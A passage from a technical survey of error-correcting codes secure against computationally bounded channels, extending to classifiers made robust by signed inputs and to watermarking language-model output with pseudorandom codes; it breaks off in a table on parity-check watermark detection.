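A storage service that lets strangers upload files and reuses its seed would want the self-seeded guarantee, since an attacker may design a file around that seed. Self-seeded codes are also easier to deploy. Silbak and Wichs give the example of software manufacturers who each pick a seed for their own encoder. Every codeword contains its seed, so any manufacturer's decoder can read any other's codewords without the manufacturers having to coordinate.

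In both versions, the encoder and decoder run in a fixed polynomial amount of time, while the attacker may use any polynomial amount. In Guruswami and Smith's codes, the designer sets a limit on the channel's running time in advance, and running the code takes longer than that limit. Silbak and Wichs object that if such a code can be run at all, an attacker with a computer about as powerful as the receiver's can compute the errors that defeat it.

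With hash folding, the sender computes one hash and two encodings, whether the attacker runs for n³ steps or n¹⁰⁰. If the hash function resists attackers with even more time, so does the code, because turning a channel that defeats the code into a collision finder adds only a polynomial amount of work. A designer who expects a stronger attacker can use a longer hash, which still takes up only a tiny fraction of a long message.

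### Binary codes

These results count errors in symbols, so a channel that flips one bit in each gigabyte symbol corrupts every symbol while changing only a tiny share of the bits. Many real channels flip scattered bits, and the useful guarantee for them covers codes whose symbols are single bits.

Folding doesn't work there, because one bit can't hold both a data part and a control part. If the control bits had their own places in the codeword, those places would be public, and the channel could concentrate its errors on them. A binary code can uniquely correct errors in less than a quarter of its bits, so the control section would have to fill more than a fraction 4p of the codeword to remain decodable. At p = 0.11, that is more than 44% of the codeword.

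In their second 2025 paper, Silbak and Wichs instead mix the hash into every bit. They treat the message and its hash as rows of bits, multiply each by a fixed matrix, and add the results modulo 2:

c = mB + h(m)G.

The matrix G on its own generates a code with a very low rate that can list-decode errors in almost half its bits. Suppose the channel adds an error pattern e and the receiver reads the result as the codeword of another message m′. Then m′B + h(m′)G = mB + h(m)G + e, and rearranging gives

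h(m′)G = (m + m′)B + h(m)G + e.

The left side is a codeword of the low-rate code. The right side is the errors plus a string that anyone can compute from m, m′ and h(m). List-decoding that string therefore gives a short list that must contain h(m′). To fool the receiver, the channel has to find an m′ whose hash is on this short list.

Silbak and Wichs use the learning-with-errors assumption (LWE) to build a hash function that prevents this. LWE is the assumption that nobody can feasibly solve a large system of linear equations, in arithmetic modulo some number, when every equation contains a small random error. Earlier work had used LWE to build hashes whose output on m′ avoids any short list computed from m′ by a rule fixed in advance. Here the rule also involves h(m), which depends on the hash function. Silbak and Wichs therefore prepare many pairs of the earlier hashes and use a universal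 one-way hash of the message to select one from each pair. Two different messages almost certainly lead to different selections in at least one pair. In that pair, the hash applied to m′ was not used to compute h(m), so the earlier guarantee applies.

The resulting codes detect errors in almost half the bits at a rate near 1. To correct errors, the designer chooses B so that the combined code can list-decode a fraction p of errors, and the receiver keeps a candidate whose hash matches. This works for every p below 1/4.

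These are seeded codes, so the receiver also needs the seed, and the attacker must choose the message before seeing the seed. Silbak and Wichs call this guarantee selective security. It is enough for a sender who fixes the text of a whole book before drawing one seed for it, but it doesn't cover an attacker who writes messages after studying the seed. Silbak and Wichs call the stronger guarantee adaptive security, and to get it they had to rely on a new conjecture about a hash that alternates between arithmetic modulo 3 and modulo 2. Even with that conjecture, their correction result holds only when p is less than a quarter of the rate, which limits errors to just under 8% of the bits.

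Later that year, *Binary Codes for Computationally Bounded Errors Under Standard Crypto Assumptions* (Lu, Silbak and Wichs, 2025) removed both restrictions. Its codes have adaptive security for every p below 1/4, and for detection they keep the rate near 1 with errors in almost half the bits. The proof works under LWE or any one of three older assumptions about problems related to factoring or discrete logarithms.

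The rate of these binary codes is that of the best efficient list-decodable codes, given by a formula known as the Blokh–Zyablov bound. Evaluating it at several error fractions shows how much remains to be gained:

| Error fraction p | Unlimited channel, Gilbert–Varshamov rate | Bounded channel, efficient codes of 2025 | Random errors, Shannon capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
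| 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.28 |

At low error fractions, the 2025 codes have a lower rate than codes that exist even against a computationally unlimited channel. However, they can be decoded efficiently, while the only known algorithms for unique decoding at the Gilbert–Varshamov rate are inefficient, as Silbak and Wichs note. At higher error fractions, the 2025 codes also have a higher rate, but it stays far below Shannon's capacity.

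Rejecting false candidates barely lowers the rates of these codes. Their rates fall short because there are few good binary codes with fast list decoders. According to *Advances in List Decoding of Polynomial Codes* (2026), constructing explicit, efficiently decodable codes that reach the list-decoding limit over a fixed alphabet, such as bits, is a major open problem. A better code would immediately raise the rates of the LWE construction if it contained a low-rate part like the one G generates.

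Lu, Silbak and Wichs (2026), in *Achieving Shannon Capacity for Computationally Bounded Errors*, reached capacity by returning to secret keys. Lipton's scheme had already reached capacity with a secret key, but only for a single message per key. The new secret-key codes remain secure even when the attacker can request encodings of chosen messages and decodings of chosen strings. They are built from pseudorandom codes, whose codewords look like random strings to anyone without the key. In a second version, anyone can encode with a public key and only the receiver holds a secret, whereas in the signature scheme the sender holds it. This version corrects any fraction p of errors below 1/4 at a rate close to 1 − H(p).

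Lu and colleagues give a heuristic way to reach the same rate with only a public seed. They take a secret-key code, obfuscate its encoding and decoding programs with the key inside, and publish the obfuscated programs as the seed. The security argument assumes ideal obfuscation, which lets people run a program but learn nothing else about it. As with the hash function of 2020, the proof holds in an idealized model, and in practice a real obfuscated program would have to replace the ideal one.

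## What the better rates depend on

Every code described so far relies on a secret key, a counter or a random seed, and each of these blocks a particular attack. The attacks show how much a designer can leave out before the gain over Hamming's limits disappears.

### Randomness the attacker cannot prepare for

For any code without randomness that exceeds Hamming's limits, some error pattern e makes decoding fail for some message m. A channel can store e in advance and add it to every codeword. Decoding then fails whenever the sender transmits m, although the channel does no searching and doesn't look at the codeword.

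An additive channel is one that always adds the same pattern. Shaltiel and Silbak, in *Explicit List-Decodable Codes with Optimal Rate for Computationally Bounded Channels*, observe that with list decoding, too, a fixed code that withstands every additive channel also withstands every channel with unlimited computing power. Limiting the attacker's computation therefore gains nothing for a fixed code.

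Finding m and e could take longer than the age of the universe, but a non-uniform attacker has them from the start. Allowing for such an attacker is a sensible precaution for a code that stays in use for decades, because if anyone finds a bad pair, everyone else can copy it.

A random seed defeats this attack because the attacker has to prepare the advice before the sender draws the seed. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible 256-bit seeds. An attacker who has stored 2⁸⁰ attacks, each of which works for one seed, has one for the right seed with probability 2⁻¹⁷⁶. A security proof must also rule out a single attack that works for many seeds, and the hash functions of the previous section rule out such attacks.

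However, randomness doesn't help against a channel with unlimited computing power. Suppose a randomized code decodes correctly with high probability against such a channel. Then for each message, there must be at least one choice of the sender's randomness for which no pattern of pn errors causes a mistake, because otherwise the channel could always find a harmful pattern. Fixing that choice for every message gives an ordinary code with the same rate that corrects all patterns of pn errors, so the randomized code can't have exceeded Hamming's limits.

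### Rival codewords

If the channel can run the encoder, it can compute a codeword for a different message m′. Silbak and Wichs describe a channel that overwrites a random half of the positions in the real codeword with symbols from this second one, so the receiver gets an even mixture of the two. The same mixture could have arisen if the sender had sent m′ and the channel had mixed in a codeword for m, so the receiver will be wrong about half the time. More redundancy doesn't help, because the attack works at every rate. This is why the hash-folding codes stop at an error fraction of 1/2.

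For bits the limit is 1/4, as it is in Hamming's model, because two codewords usually agree in about half their positions already.

The limits are higher for error detection because the receiver can raise an alarm when it gets a mixture of two codewords. To avoid an alarm, the channel has to replace the whole codeword with the rival one. This may mean changing nearly every symbol when the symbols are large, but only about half of them when they are bits. The detection codes of Silbak and Wichs come close to both limits.

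The signature scheme can correct more errors than this because the channel can't sign a rival message and the counter shows which genuine messages are old. Micali and colleagues prove that the scheme needs the counter, the secret and the limit on the channel's computation by giving an attack for each case where one is missing.

**No state.** Suppose the sender and receiver can have any keys, but neither keeps a counter or any other record. The channel delivers the codeword for m unchanged and keeps a copy. When the sender transmits m′, the channel delivers a mixture of the new codeword and the old one. Even with secret keys, the receiver can't tell which message is newer, because both codewords are genuine.

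Suppose the sender keeps a counter, but the channel knows everything the sender knows. The channel can then run the encoder with the current counter value and produce a rival codeword that looks as recent as the real one. This works even if the receiver keeps records and has secrets of its own.

**No limit on computation.** Suppose the sender has a secret signing key and a counter, while the receiver uses only public information and keeps no records. For each codeword, the channel computes how the receiver would decode every string the channel could produce within its error budget. If some string would make the receiver fail at least half the time, the channel delivers that string. Otherwise it delivers the codeword intact and waits for the next one.

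With large symbols, the channel in this third case has to wait for at most two messages. Let r be a string halfway between the first two codewords. If the channel found no attack on the first message, the receiver decodes r to the first message more than half the time. The channel can therefore deliver r when the sender transmits the second message, and the receiver will probably decode it to the wrong message.

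When the symbols are bits, the channel also needs two codewords that differ in fewer than half their positions. The Plotkin bound guarantees only one such pair among any 2n + 1 codewords, so the channel's guaranteed chances of success are lower. The table gives these chances for an error fraction just above the limit.

| What is missing | Source of the rival codeword | Chance with large symbols | Chance with 1,000-bit codewords |
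|---|---|---|---|
| State | An earlier transmission | 1/2 | About 1 in 4 million |
| Secret | The channel's own encoding | 1/2 | About 1 in 2,000 |
| Limit on computation | An earlier transmission | 1/2 | 1/2, within 2,001 messages |

A chance of 1 in 4 million is small, but it falls only in proportion to 1/n² as the codewords get longer. Cryptographers require the attacker's chance to fall faster than one over any polynomial, so that an attacker who tries a feasible number of times still almost certainly fails.

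These results are consistent with the codes of Grossman and colleagues and of Silbak and Wichs, which need neither a secret nor a counter, because the two sets of results apply to different error fractions. Micali and colleagues show that a secret and state are necessary above 1/2 for large symbols and above 1/4 for bits. The public-randomness codes stay below those limits, where they offer a higher rate. The binary codes of Lu and colleagues stop at 1/4 because of the limit for bits, and so do the public-key codes of 2026, since anyone can run their encoder.

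### A hard problem

Codes can beat the Singleton bound against every feasible channel only if the problems that the hash-folding codes rely on are hard. For seeded codes, Silbak and Wichs prove this by building a collision-resistant hash function from the code.

A seeded code that detects errors in a fraction p of its symbols and has a rate R above 1 − p can be turned into a collision-resistant hash function. The hash of a message is the first (1 − p)n symbols of its n-symbol codeword, computed with the public seed. The message is Rn symbols long, so the hash is shorter. If two messages had the same hash, their codewords would differ in at most pn symbols. An attacker who found two such messages could wait for the sender to transmit the first codeword, change it into the second, and have the receiver accept the wrong message without detecting an error. Since the code is secure, finding two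 such messages must be infeasible.

A similar argument works for error correction. Suppose a code with 1,000-symbol codewords and a rate of 0.7 corrects 300 errors. It must be infeasible to find two codewords that differ in 600 symbols or fewer. Otherwise, an attacker could compute a string within 300 changes of both, and the receiver would decode it incorrectly for at least one of the two messages. Codewords that agree on their first 400 symbols differ in at most 600, so those first 400 symbols are a collision-resistant hash of the 700-symbol message.

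In a randomized code the sender draws new randomness for every message, and the codeword may keep that randomness hidden. Silbak and Wichs therefore use a different argument for these codes. They start from a theorem of Russell Impagliazzo and Michael Luby. If one-way functions did not exist, then anyone could run any efficient function backwards, picking nearly at random among the inputs that produce a given output. A channel could use this ability to defeat a detection code with R above 1 − p:

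1. It reads the first (1 − p)n symbols of the codeword.
2. It picks, nearly at random, a message m′ and randomness r′ whose codeword begins with the same symbols.
3. It replaces the remaining pn symbols with those of the codeword it has picked.

The symbols the channel keeps contain fewer bits than the message, so they can't determine which message the sender chose, and m′ differs from m at least half the time. The receiver gets a valid codeword for m′ and has no reason to report an error. To defeat an error-correcting code, the channel keeps the first (1 − 2p)n symbols and replaces a random half of the rest, so the receiver can't tell whether m or m′ was the original.

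Together with the constructions in the previous section, this settles which assumptions are needed for large symbols. Randomized codes that beat the Singleton bound exist exactly when one-way functions do, and seeded codes that beat it exist exactly when collision-resistant hash functions do. If the problems these functions rely on all turned out to be easy, a bounded channel could do as much damage as an unlimited one.

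The theorem leaves two cases open. The first is binary codes. Even Shannon's capacity, 1 − H(p), never exceeds the Singleton bound of 1 − 2p (at p = 0.11, they are 0.50 and 0.78), so a binary code can improve greatly on what is possible against an unlimited channel without beating that bound. The second is codes that only have to withstand channels with a fixed time limit, such as n³ steps, because the channel in the proof may need more time than that.

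### Codes that outspend the channel

Guruswami and Smith's binary codes reach Shannon's capacity without a shared secret or any cryptographic assumption, but the encoder and decoder must do more computation than the channel can.

The codes with better rates start from Lipton's scheme, in which the sender shuffles and masks the codeword and the receiver needs the secret seeds to undo both. Lipton notes in *Strong Codes For Weak Channels* that the "obvious" way to avoid sharing a secret in advance is to send it over the channel, but that this takes great care. The seeds have to travel in the same codeword as the message, and a channel that could locate them would concentrate its errors there.

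Guruswami and Smith call the seeds the control information and hide it as follows:

1. The sender draws three random seeds, one for the shuffle, one for the mask and one for a set of secret positions.
2. The sender encodes the message with a code for random noise, shuffles and masks the result, and cuts it into short blocks. These are the payload blocks.
3. The sender encodes the three seeds with a Reed–Solomon code of low rate, then encodes each of its symbols again with a small randomized code. The outputs are the control blocks, which look like random bits to the channel.
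4. The sender inserts the control blocks among the payload blocks at the secret positions.

The receiver doesn't know the positions either, so it tries to decode every block as if it were a control block. Most of the results are meaningless, but enough are right for a Reed–Solomon list decoder to produce a short list of candidates for the three seeds. For each candidate, the receiver removes the control blocks, undoes the mask and the shuffle, and decodes the payload. The resulting list of messages very likely includes the right one.

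Enough control blocks survive because the channel can't find them. Suppose the channel may flip 11% of the bits. If more than 92% of the blocks had more than 12% of their bits wrong, the total would exceed 11%, so at least 8% of the blocks must have no more than 12% wrong. The control blocks are in secret positions and look like the rest, so about the same share of them stays within that limit. The Reed–Solomon code has enough redundancy to recover the seeds from that share. Since the control blocks can take up as little as 1% of the codeword, they hardly reduce the rate.

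A channel that can run the decoder defeats the scheme. It recovers the seeds from the undamaged codeword, uses them to locate the control blocks, and replaces those blocks with random bits. This changes about half the bits in 1% of the codeword, or 0.5% of the total, which is well within the channel's budget of 11%. The receiver can then no longer recover the seeds, so it cannot read the payload.

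Shaltiel and Silbak give a more general reason why this approach can't protect against such a channel. The security proof relies on the channel being unable to distinguish encodings of different messages. A decoder with no more power than the channel couldn't distinguish them either, so it couldn't recover the message even without errors.

### How much the encoder and decoder have to spend

A fixed limit on the channel's computing power removes the need for a cryptographic assumption because only a limited number of channels can meet it. Guruswami and Smith model a channel as a circuit of logic gates and measure its computing power by the number of gates, T. For the small code that produces the control blocks, they choose a random table of about T¹⁰ strings. The table fails to look random to a given circuit with probability e^(−T⁸), ignoring constants in the exponent. There are only about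 e^(T log T) circuits of that size, so a random table almost certainly looks random to all of them.

The designer can publish the table, because the channel's circuit is too small to read all of it. But the decoder tries every entry for every block. For a 1,000-bit codeword and a channel with n² gates, T is a million and the table has 10⁶⁰ entries. The counting argument would also work with slightly more than T³ entries, but that is still more than 10¹⁸. Encoding and decoding take polynomial time in theory, but no computer could run the decoder at this length.

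Shaltiel and Silbak replaced the random choices with an explicit construction in their 2016 paper. It assumes that some problem solvable in exponential time requires circuits of exponential size. Any fully explicit code needs some assumption of this kind. If a harmful error pattern exists, a channel can find it in exponential time by trying every pattern. If a code is safe from circuits of size n^c but not from an unlimited channel, then no circuit of that size can carry out this search. Proving that an explicit code has this property would therefore also prove that some problem solvable in exponential time needs circuits larger than n^c. Shaltiel and Silbak wrote in 2022 that nobody could prove such bounds.

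The same 2016 paper shows that a code doesn't always need more computing steps than the channel. If the error fraction is small, some of its codes, whose encoder and decoder run in a fixed polynomial time, withstand circuits with more than polynomially many gates. These circuits have constant depth, so a signal passes through only a fixed number of gates between input and output. They can't carry out long chains of dependent steps, so they can't run the decoder despite their size.

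Guruswami and Smith's receiver ends up with a list because the channel can insert fake control blocks. *Error Correcting Codes that Achieve BSC Capacity* (Shaltiel and Silbak, 2022) removed this limitation for every error fraction below 1/4. Its code has additional properties that let the receiver pick out the right candidate. For example, a channel that gets a random-looking string can't find any codeword that differs from it in at most a fraction 2p of the bits. These codes still have a randomly chosen part, but *Explicit Codes for Poly-Size Circuits and Functions that are Hard to Sample* (Shaltiel and Silbak, 2023) made them explicit under a stronger assumption, which also covers circuits that can guess.

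At p = 0.11, these codes have about twice the rate of the public-seed codes of 2025. The higher rate holds only if the channel can't run the decoder, and a human attacker usually can run it.

### Why extra computing does not help above 1/4

Guruswami and Smith prove that unique decoding of bits is impossible above an error fraction of 1/4, even against a very simple channel. The channel stores one other codeword, s, computed in advance. As each bit of the transmitted codeword c arrives, the channel outputs either that bit or the corresponding bit of s, each with probability 1/2.

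The outcome would be the same if the sender had transmitted s and the channel had stored c, so the receiver will be wrong about half the time if s encodes a different message. On average, the codewords of two random messages differ in at most half their bits, and the channel changes about half of those, or at most a quarter of all the bits.

To stay strictly within a budget, the channel only needs to count the bits it has changed and stop in time. Guruswami and Smith prove that a channel with a budget of 1/4 + ν, for any small ν above zero, still causes errors with a probability proportional to ν. When the channel may change 30% of the bits, their argument gives a chance of error of at least about 4.5% for long codewords. Unlike the guarantees in the table above, this bound doesn't shrink as the codewords get longer.

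The channel never runs the encoder or the decoder, so making them require more computation doesn't help. The channel has the rival codeword as advice, which remains useful because valid codewords stay valid for every transmission. A secret key can prevent this, since an outsider then doesn't know in advance which strings the receiver will accept.

The capacity for unique decoding therefore drops abruptly at an error fraction of 1/4. The 2022 codes have a rate of about 0.19 just below that fraction, and no positive rate is possible just above it. List decoding has no such drop, and Guruswami and Smith's codes have a positive rate up to an error fraction of 1/2.

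### Channels that see less

A limit on the channel's information may replace a limit on its computation. An additive channel is the extreme case. It may have access to the code and the message and take unlimited time to choose its error pattern, but it must choose before the sender draws any randomness. Guruswami and Smith reach rates close to 1 − H(p) against such channels, with unique decoding for every p below 1/2 and no unproven assumption.

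A simpler, inefficient version of their code shows why this is possible. It uses a linear code, in which the sum of two codewords is always another codeword. After list decoding, each wrong candidate then equals the true message plus an offset that depends only on the error pattern. The sender divides the message into d pieces m₁, …, m_d, treats them as numbers in a finite field, draws a random number r from the same field, and computes the check value

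f(m, r) = r^(d+2) + m₁r + m₂r² + … + m_d r^d.

The sender then encodes m, r and f(m, r) together. The channel fixes its errors, and therefore the offsets, before the sender draws r. A wrong candidate passes the check only if r is a root of a particular polynomial of degree at most d + 1, which has at most d + 1 roots. With 999 pieces of 128 bits each, the chance of this is at most 1,000/2¹²⁸, or about 2⁻¹¹⁸. The two extra numbers take up only 0.2% of the encoded text. If the channel could see r before choosing its errors, it could pick an offset that makes a wrong candidate pass the check.

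A causal channel reads the bits in order and has to decide whether to flip each one before it reads the next. Even with unlimited computing power, it can't reduce the capacity below Shannon's 1 − H(p) when p is under about 0.08. For larger p the capacity is lower than that, and above 1/4 it is zero.

Also limiting the causal channel's memory restores the full rate for every p below 1/4. *Explicit Uniquely Decodable Codes for Space Bounded Channels That Achieve List-Decoding Capacity* (Shaltiel and Silbak, 2020) gives efficient codes for this case that require no unproven assumption or randomly generated table.

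| Limit on the channel | Where unique decoding reaches 1 − H(p) | Unproven assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Can't see the codeword | p below 1/2 | None |
| Reads bits in order | p up to about 0.08 | None |
| Reads bits in order and has little memory | p below 1/4 | None |
| Fixed polynomial amount of computation | p below 1/4 | None if part of the code is random |

### Conditions to check in a learned model

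Anyone who claims that a learned model is safe from attackers with limited computation would need to show which of these conditions hold:

- **Preparation of inputs.** Someone can add redundancy, a hash or a signature to the input before the attacker alters it.
- **Late randomness.** The defender draws some randomness after the attacker has prepared, and an attack that works for one draw rarely works for another.
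- **A hard problem.** Anyone who can find successful attacks can also solve a problem that experts believe to be infeasible.
- **Limited changes.** The attacker can't move an input halfway to a valid input with a different answer, unless a secret and some record of earlier inputs let the defender reject the rival.
- **An attacker who can run the defence.** The guarantee still holds when the attacker can run the model and any checks around it. Otherwise, something has to stop the attacker from doing so, such as a secret key or a cost the attacker can't afford.

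## Classifiers and watermarks with the same kind of guarantee

Some classifiers have the same kind of guarantee as Lipton's codes. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) constructs classifiers that withstand every computationally bounded attacker, though one with unlimited computing power can defeat them. In the paper's tasks, the source of the data signs each input before the attacker sees it. Cryptographers have since used codes with related guarantees to watermark the output of AI models.

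### The attack game

Garg and colleagues define robustness through a game between a challenger and an attacker, as cryptographers do for signatures:

1. The challenger draws training examples and trains a classifier h on them.
2. The challenger draws one more example, an input x with correct label y, and gives both to the attacker.
3. The attacker may run h on any input and draw further examples from the same source, and then submits an input x′.

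The classifier h outputs either a label or ⋆, which means that it rejects the input as tampered with. An attacker who changes x to x′ wins if x′ differs from x in at most b positions and h gives x′ a wrong label. A rejection doesn't count as a win here, because the classifier has detected the tampering. An attacker who submits x unchanged wins if h outputs anything other than the correct label y, including ⋆. If rejecting an unchanged input didn't count, a classifier that rejected every input would look perfectly robust.

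The adversarial risk of h is the highest probability of winning that any attacker can achieve. The classifier has computational risk at most R if every feasible attacker wins with probability at most R plus a negligible amount. Neither risk can be lower than the ordinary error rate, because the attacker can always submit x unchanged.

The challenger's steps are also feasible, at least when the learning algorithm is fast and the examples are easy to generate. Anyone who claims to have broken such a classifier can then prove it by playing the game and winning more often than the guarantee allows.

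### Signing the inputs

The construction starts with any classifier h that mislabels only a small fraction α of clean inputs but can be fooled by small changes to them. Garg and colleagues wrap h in a signature check, which takes three steps to get right.

In the first version, the source holds a secret signing key and attaches a signature σ to each input x. The wrapped classifier checks the signature with the public verification key. It outputs h(x) if the signature is valid and ⋆ if it isn't. An attacker who alters x would have to forge a signature on the altered input to get any output other than ⋆.

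This version doesn't fit the standard definition of a learning task, in which the learner sees only examples, because someone also has to supply the verification key. Garg and colleagues point out that if extra information were allowed, someone could simply supply a robust classifier. The attacker may also be able to reuse signatures by replacing one signed input with another that is similar enough, along with its signature.

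In the second version, the source draws a fresh pair of keys for every example and attaches the verification key to the input. A signature copied from another example now fails the check, so the fresh key serves the same purpose as the counter in the signature scheme of Micali and colleagues. However, the attacker can generate a new pair of keys, sign the altered input, and replace the attached verification key with the new one.

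The third version makes that replacement too expensive. The source encodes the verification key with an error-correcting code, and the input becomes

(x, σ, [vk]),

where [vk] is the encoded key. If [vk] has n bits and the code corrects a fraction e of errors, an attacker who makes at most en changes can't alter the key that the classifier decodes.

By Theorem 8 of the paper, the wrapped classifier has computational risk at most α, its error rate on clean inputs, against feasible attackers who make up to en changes. An unlimited attacker who can fool the original h with b changes can fool the wrapped classifier with at most b + ℓ changes, where ℓ is the length of a signature.

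The proof turns a successful attacker into a forger. The forger receives a verification key, draws an example x, requests one signature on it, encodes the key and gives the result to the attacker. If the attacker wins without altering x, then h was already wrong about x, which happens with probability α. If the attacker wins with a different x′, the signature on x′ is valid under the original key, so the forger has a forgery. Each key signs only one input, so the signature scheme only needs to be secure for a single use. To keep signatures much shorter than the rest of the input, Garg and colleagues assume one-way functions that take exponential time to invert.

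### An example with numbers

Suppose the inputs are images of 28 × 28 pixels, with one bit per pixel. The original classifier mislabels 2% of clean images, and an attacker can fool it on 90% of images by flipping at most 20 pixels. Verification keys have 256 bits and signatures have 512. The source encodes each key with a code that corrects 1,000 errors in 10,000 bits.

| Part of the input | Length in bits |
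|---|---|
| Image | 784 |
| Signature | 512 |
| Encoded verification key | 10,000 |
| Total | 11,296 |

An attacker with unlimited computing power flips up to 20 pixels, finds a valid signature for the altered image by exhaustive search, and writes it over the old one. This takes at most 532 changes and succeeds on at least 90% of images. An attacker limited to feasible computation succeeds only about 2% of the time, even when allowed 1,000 changes.

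An attacker who can make a thousand changes can replace the whole image, but the classifier would still reject the new image because its signature wouldn't be valid. The protection comes entirely from the signature, and the original classifier inside the wrapper is as easy to fool as before.

In coding terms, the wrapper detects errors but doesn't correct them. One flipped pixel makes the classifier reject the image, so ordinary noise can easily make it unusable, as can an attacker who only wants to prevent an answer.

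The encoded key has to be long because anyone can generate a complete rival input with its own key and signature. A binary code can correct errors in less than a quarter of its bits, so the encoded key must have more than 4,000 bits to allow 1,000 changes.

### A classifier that must always answer

A self-driving car can't decline to classify a traffic sign. Garg and colleagues therefore give a second construction in which the classifier always outputs 0 or 1.

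Each input contains an encoded string x, an encoded verification key and n copies of another string σ. σ is a valid signature on x if the label is 1, and a random string that isn't a valid signature if the label is 0. The classifier outputs 1 if at least one of the n copies is valid.

This classifier makes no mistakes on clean inputs. To turn a 1 into a 0, an attacker has to spoil all n copies, which takes at least n changes, but the limit is en. To turn a 0 into a 1, the attacker has to forge a signature. By Theorem 14, feasible attackers have a negligible chance of winning. An unlimited attacker can forge a signature and write it over one copy, with at most ℓ changes. Half of the inputs have label 0, so this attacker raises the adversarial risk to 1/2.

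This gap depends on the choice of classifier. A majority vote among the n copies would also withstand attackers with unlimited computation, because each change affects only one copy and the attacker can change fewer than half of them. The theorem shows that limiting the attacker's computation can protect a particular classifier that would otherwise fail, which is weaker than showing that robustness on this task requires such a limit.

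Garg and colleagues' first construction comes closer to the stronger claim. If one-way functions exist, there are tasks for which no feasible learning algorithm can find a classifier that withstands unlimited attackers. Adding signatures to the inputs of such a task doesn't change this, but the new task has a classifier that withstands feasible attackers.

### Fewer parameters against feasible attackers

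*Overparameterization from Computational Constraints* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which a model needs no parameters to withstand computationally bounded attackers, but a great many to withstand unbounded ones.

Each input in this task contains the correct answer, a bit b, in two forms. For the signed copy, the source signs b with a fresh key and uses a list-decodable Reed–Solomon code to encode b and the signature together. The masked copy is b plus the parity of certain bits of a long secret string s. All inputs share the same s, but each specifies which bits of s to use. Strong error-correcting codes protect the verification key, the masked copy and the instructions for computing the parity.

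Against computationally bounded attackers, the model can ignore the masked copy and decode the signed one as the receiver does in the signature scheme of Micali and colleagues. It needs no training, and it recovers the right answer where the 2019 wrapper would only raise an alarm.

An unlimited attacker forges a signature on the opposite answer and overwrites half of the signed copy with the forgery. The decoder's list then contains both answers with valid signatures, so the model has to use the masked copy. A model that has learned s can compute the parity and recover b. A model whose parameters have half as many bits as s can do little better than guess the parity, and the paper proves that its error rate under attack is at least 1/3.

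The secret string can be longer than the input by any polynomial factor. If it had a billion bits, a model would need more than 500 million bits of parameters to withstand attackers with unlimited computation. The same paper proves that limiting the learner's computation can instead increase the model size needed. In another task, a learner with limited computation needs a much larger model than an unlimited one, and an even larger model if it has to be robust.

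### Why a gap requires a hard problem

Codes can beat the Singleton bound only if certain problems are hard, and Garg and colleagues proved a similar result for classifiers in 2019. They assumed that the learning algorithm is feasible, that examples are easy to generate, and that feasible attackers win the game with probability at most α while unlimited attackers win with a noticeably higher probability β. Under these assumptions, they proved in Theorem 18 that it is possible to generate problems that are hard on average but are in NP, meaning their solutions are easy to check.

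The generator trains a classifier h and draws a new example (x, y). A successful attack is an input x′ within b changes of x that h mislabels. Because a proposed attack is easy to check, the generator can turn the problem of finding one into a logical formula to be satisfied by setting its variables to true or false.

In the image example, at least 90% of these formulas have a solution, but a feasible algorithm finds one only about 2% of the time. The generator can widen this gap by bundling many formulas and requiring solutions to at least 46% of them, halfway between the two figures. A bundle almost certainly has enough solvable formulas. Further bundling makes a feasible algorithm's chance of success negligible.

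This conclusion is stronger than P ≠ NP, which would guarantee only that some instances, perhaps very rare ones, are hard. But it is weaker than the existence of one-way functions. Someone with a one-way function can generate a hard puzzle together with its solution, whereas the generator here outputs only the puzzle. Garg and colleagues leave open whether a gap between α and β implies that one-way functions exist.

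The theorem also applies to an ordinary image classifier if its images come from an efficient generator. Limiting the attacker's computation can make such a classifier safer only if adversarial examples for it are computationally hard to find.

### Inputs that nobody has signed

Ordinary photographs, emails and spoken commands usually carry no signatures. Garg and colleagues leave open whether computational robustness is achievable for natural tasks such as image classification. They find it plausible because the number of ways to alter an input grows exponentially with its dimension, so an attacker with limited computation may do much worse than one with unlimited computation. The size of the search space is weak evidence, though, because many large spaces are easy to search. Computationally feasible attacks are also already known for inputs whose coordinates are independent.

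If a camera signed every photograph it took, the signature would reveal changes made between the camera and the classifier. But if someone had put stickers on a street sign before the camera photographed it, the camera would produce a valid signature on an adversarial example. A source that knew the correct label could sign the label instead, and nobody would need the classifier. Signing inputs is therefore useful mainly when a trustworthy device records the data, the tampering happens later, and the device can't do the classification itself.

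An AI model's output is easier to protect in this way because the developer controls how the model produces it and can encode something in it before anyone else sees it.

### Hiding a codeword in generated text

A watermark is a hidden signal in generated text or images that a detector can find later. In *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, Christ and Gunn (2024) built watermarks from pseudorandom codes, which look random and which Lu and colleagues later used to reach Shannon's capacity. Someone with the key can decode the codewords despite errors and tell them apart from unrelated strings. A basic watermark needs to encode only one message, that the model produced the text.

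A language model computes probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word), then picks a token at random. Christ and Gunn replace this randomness with the bits of a codeword. In the simplest case, every token is a bit. Suppose the model assigns probability q to the token 1, and the next bit of the codeword is c.

- If q is at most 1/2, the sampler picks 1 with probability 2q when c = 1, and never when c = 0.
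- If q is above 1/2, the sampler always picks 1 when c = 1, and picks it with probability 2q − 1 when c = 0.

At q = 0.3, the two probabilities are 60% and 0%. Without the key, c looks like a fair coin toss, so the token is 1 with the usual probability of 30%. No feasible test could detect a drop in the quality of the text, since such a test would distinguish codewords from random strings.

The finished text is a noisy copy of the codeword. A token matches its codeword bit with probability 1/2 + min(q, 1 − q), which is 100% at q = 0.5, 80% at q = 0.3 and only 51% at q = 0.01. Predictable passages therefore carry very little of the watermark.

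The codeword in effect passes through two channels, the model's sampling and then any editing of the text. If sampling corrupts 20% of the bits and an editor then flips a random 10%, about 26% are wrong when the detector reads them. The detector doesn't need the prompt or the model, because it treats the text as the received string.

Christ and Gunn build their code from secret parity checks. Each check is a small set of positions, and the encoder produces strings in which the bits in every set add up to an even number. It then flips a few bits at random. The detector counts how many of the sets have an even sum. In an unrelated string, about half of them do. In a codeword with a fraction ε of its bits flipped, a set of t positions has an even sum with probability

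1/2 + (1 − 2ε)^t / 2.

Larger sets are harder for an attacker to find but give the detector a weaker signal. The table assumes 10,000-bit codewords with 20% of the bits wrong, and counts a detection as clear if the result is five standard deviations above chance.

| Positions per check | Checks with an even sum | Checks needed for a clear detection | Possible sets an attacker would have to test |
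|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.8% | About 540 | 2 × 10¹¹ |
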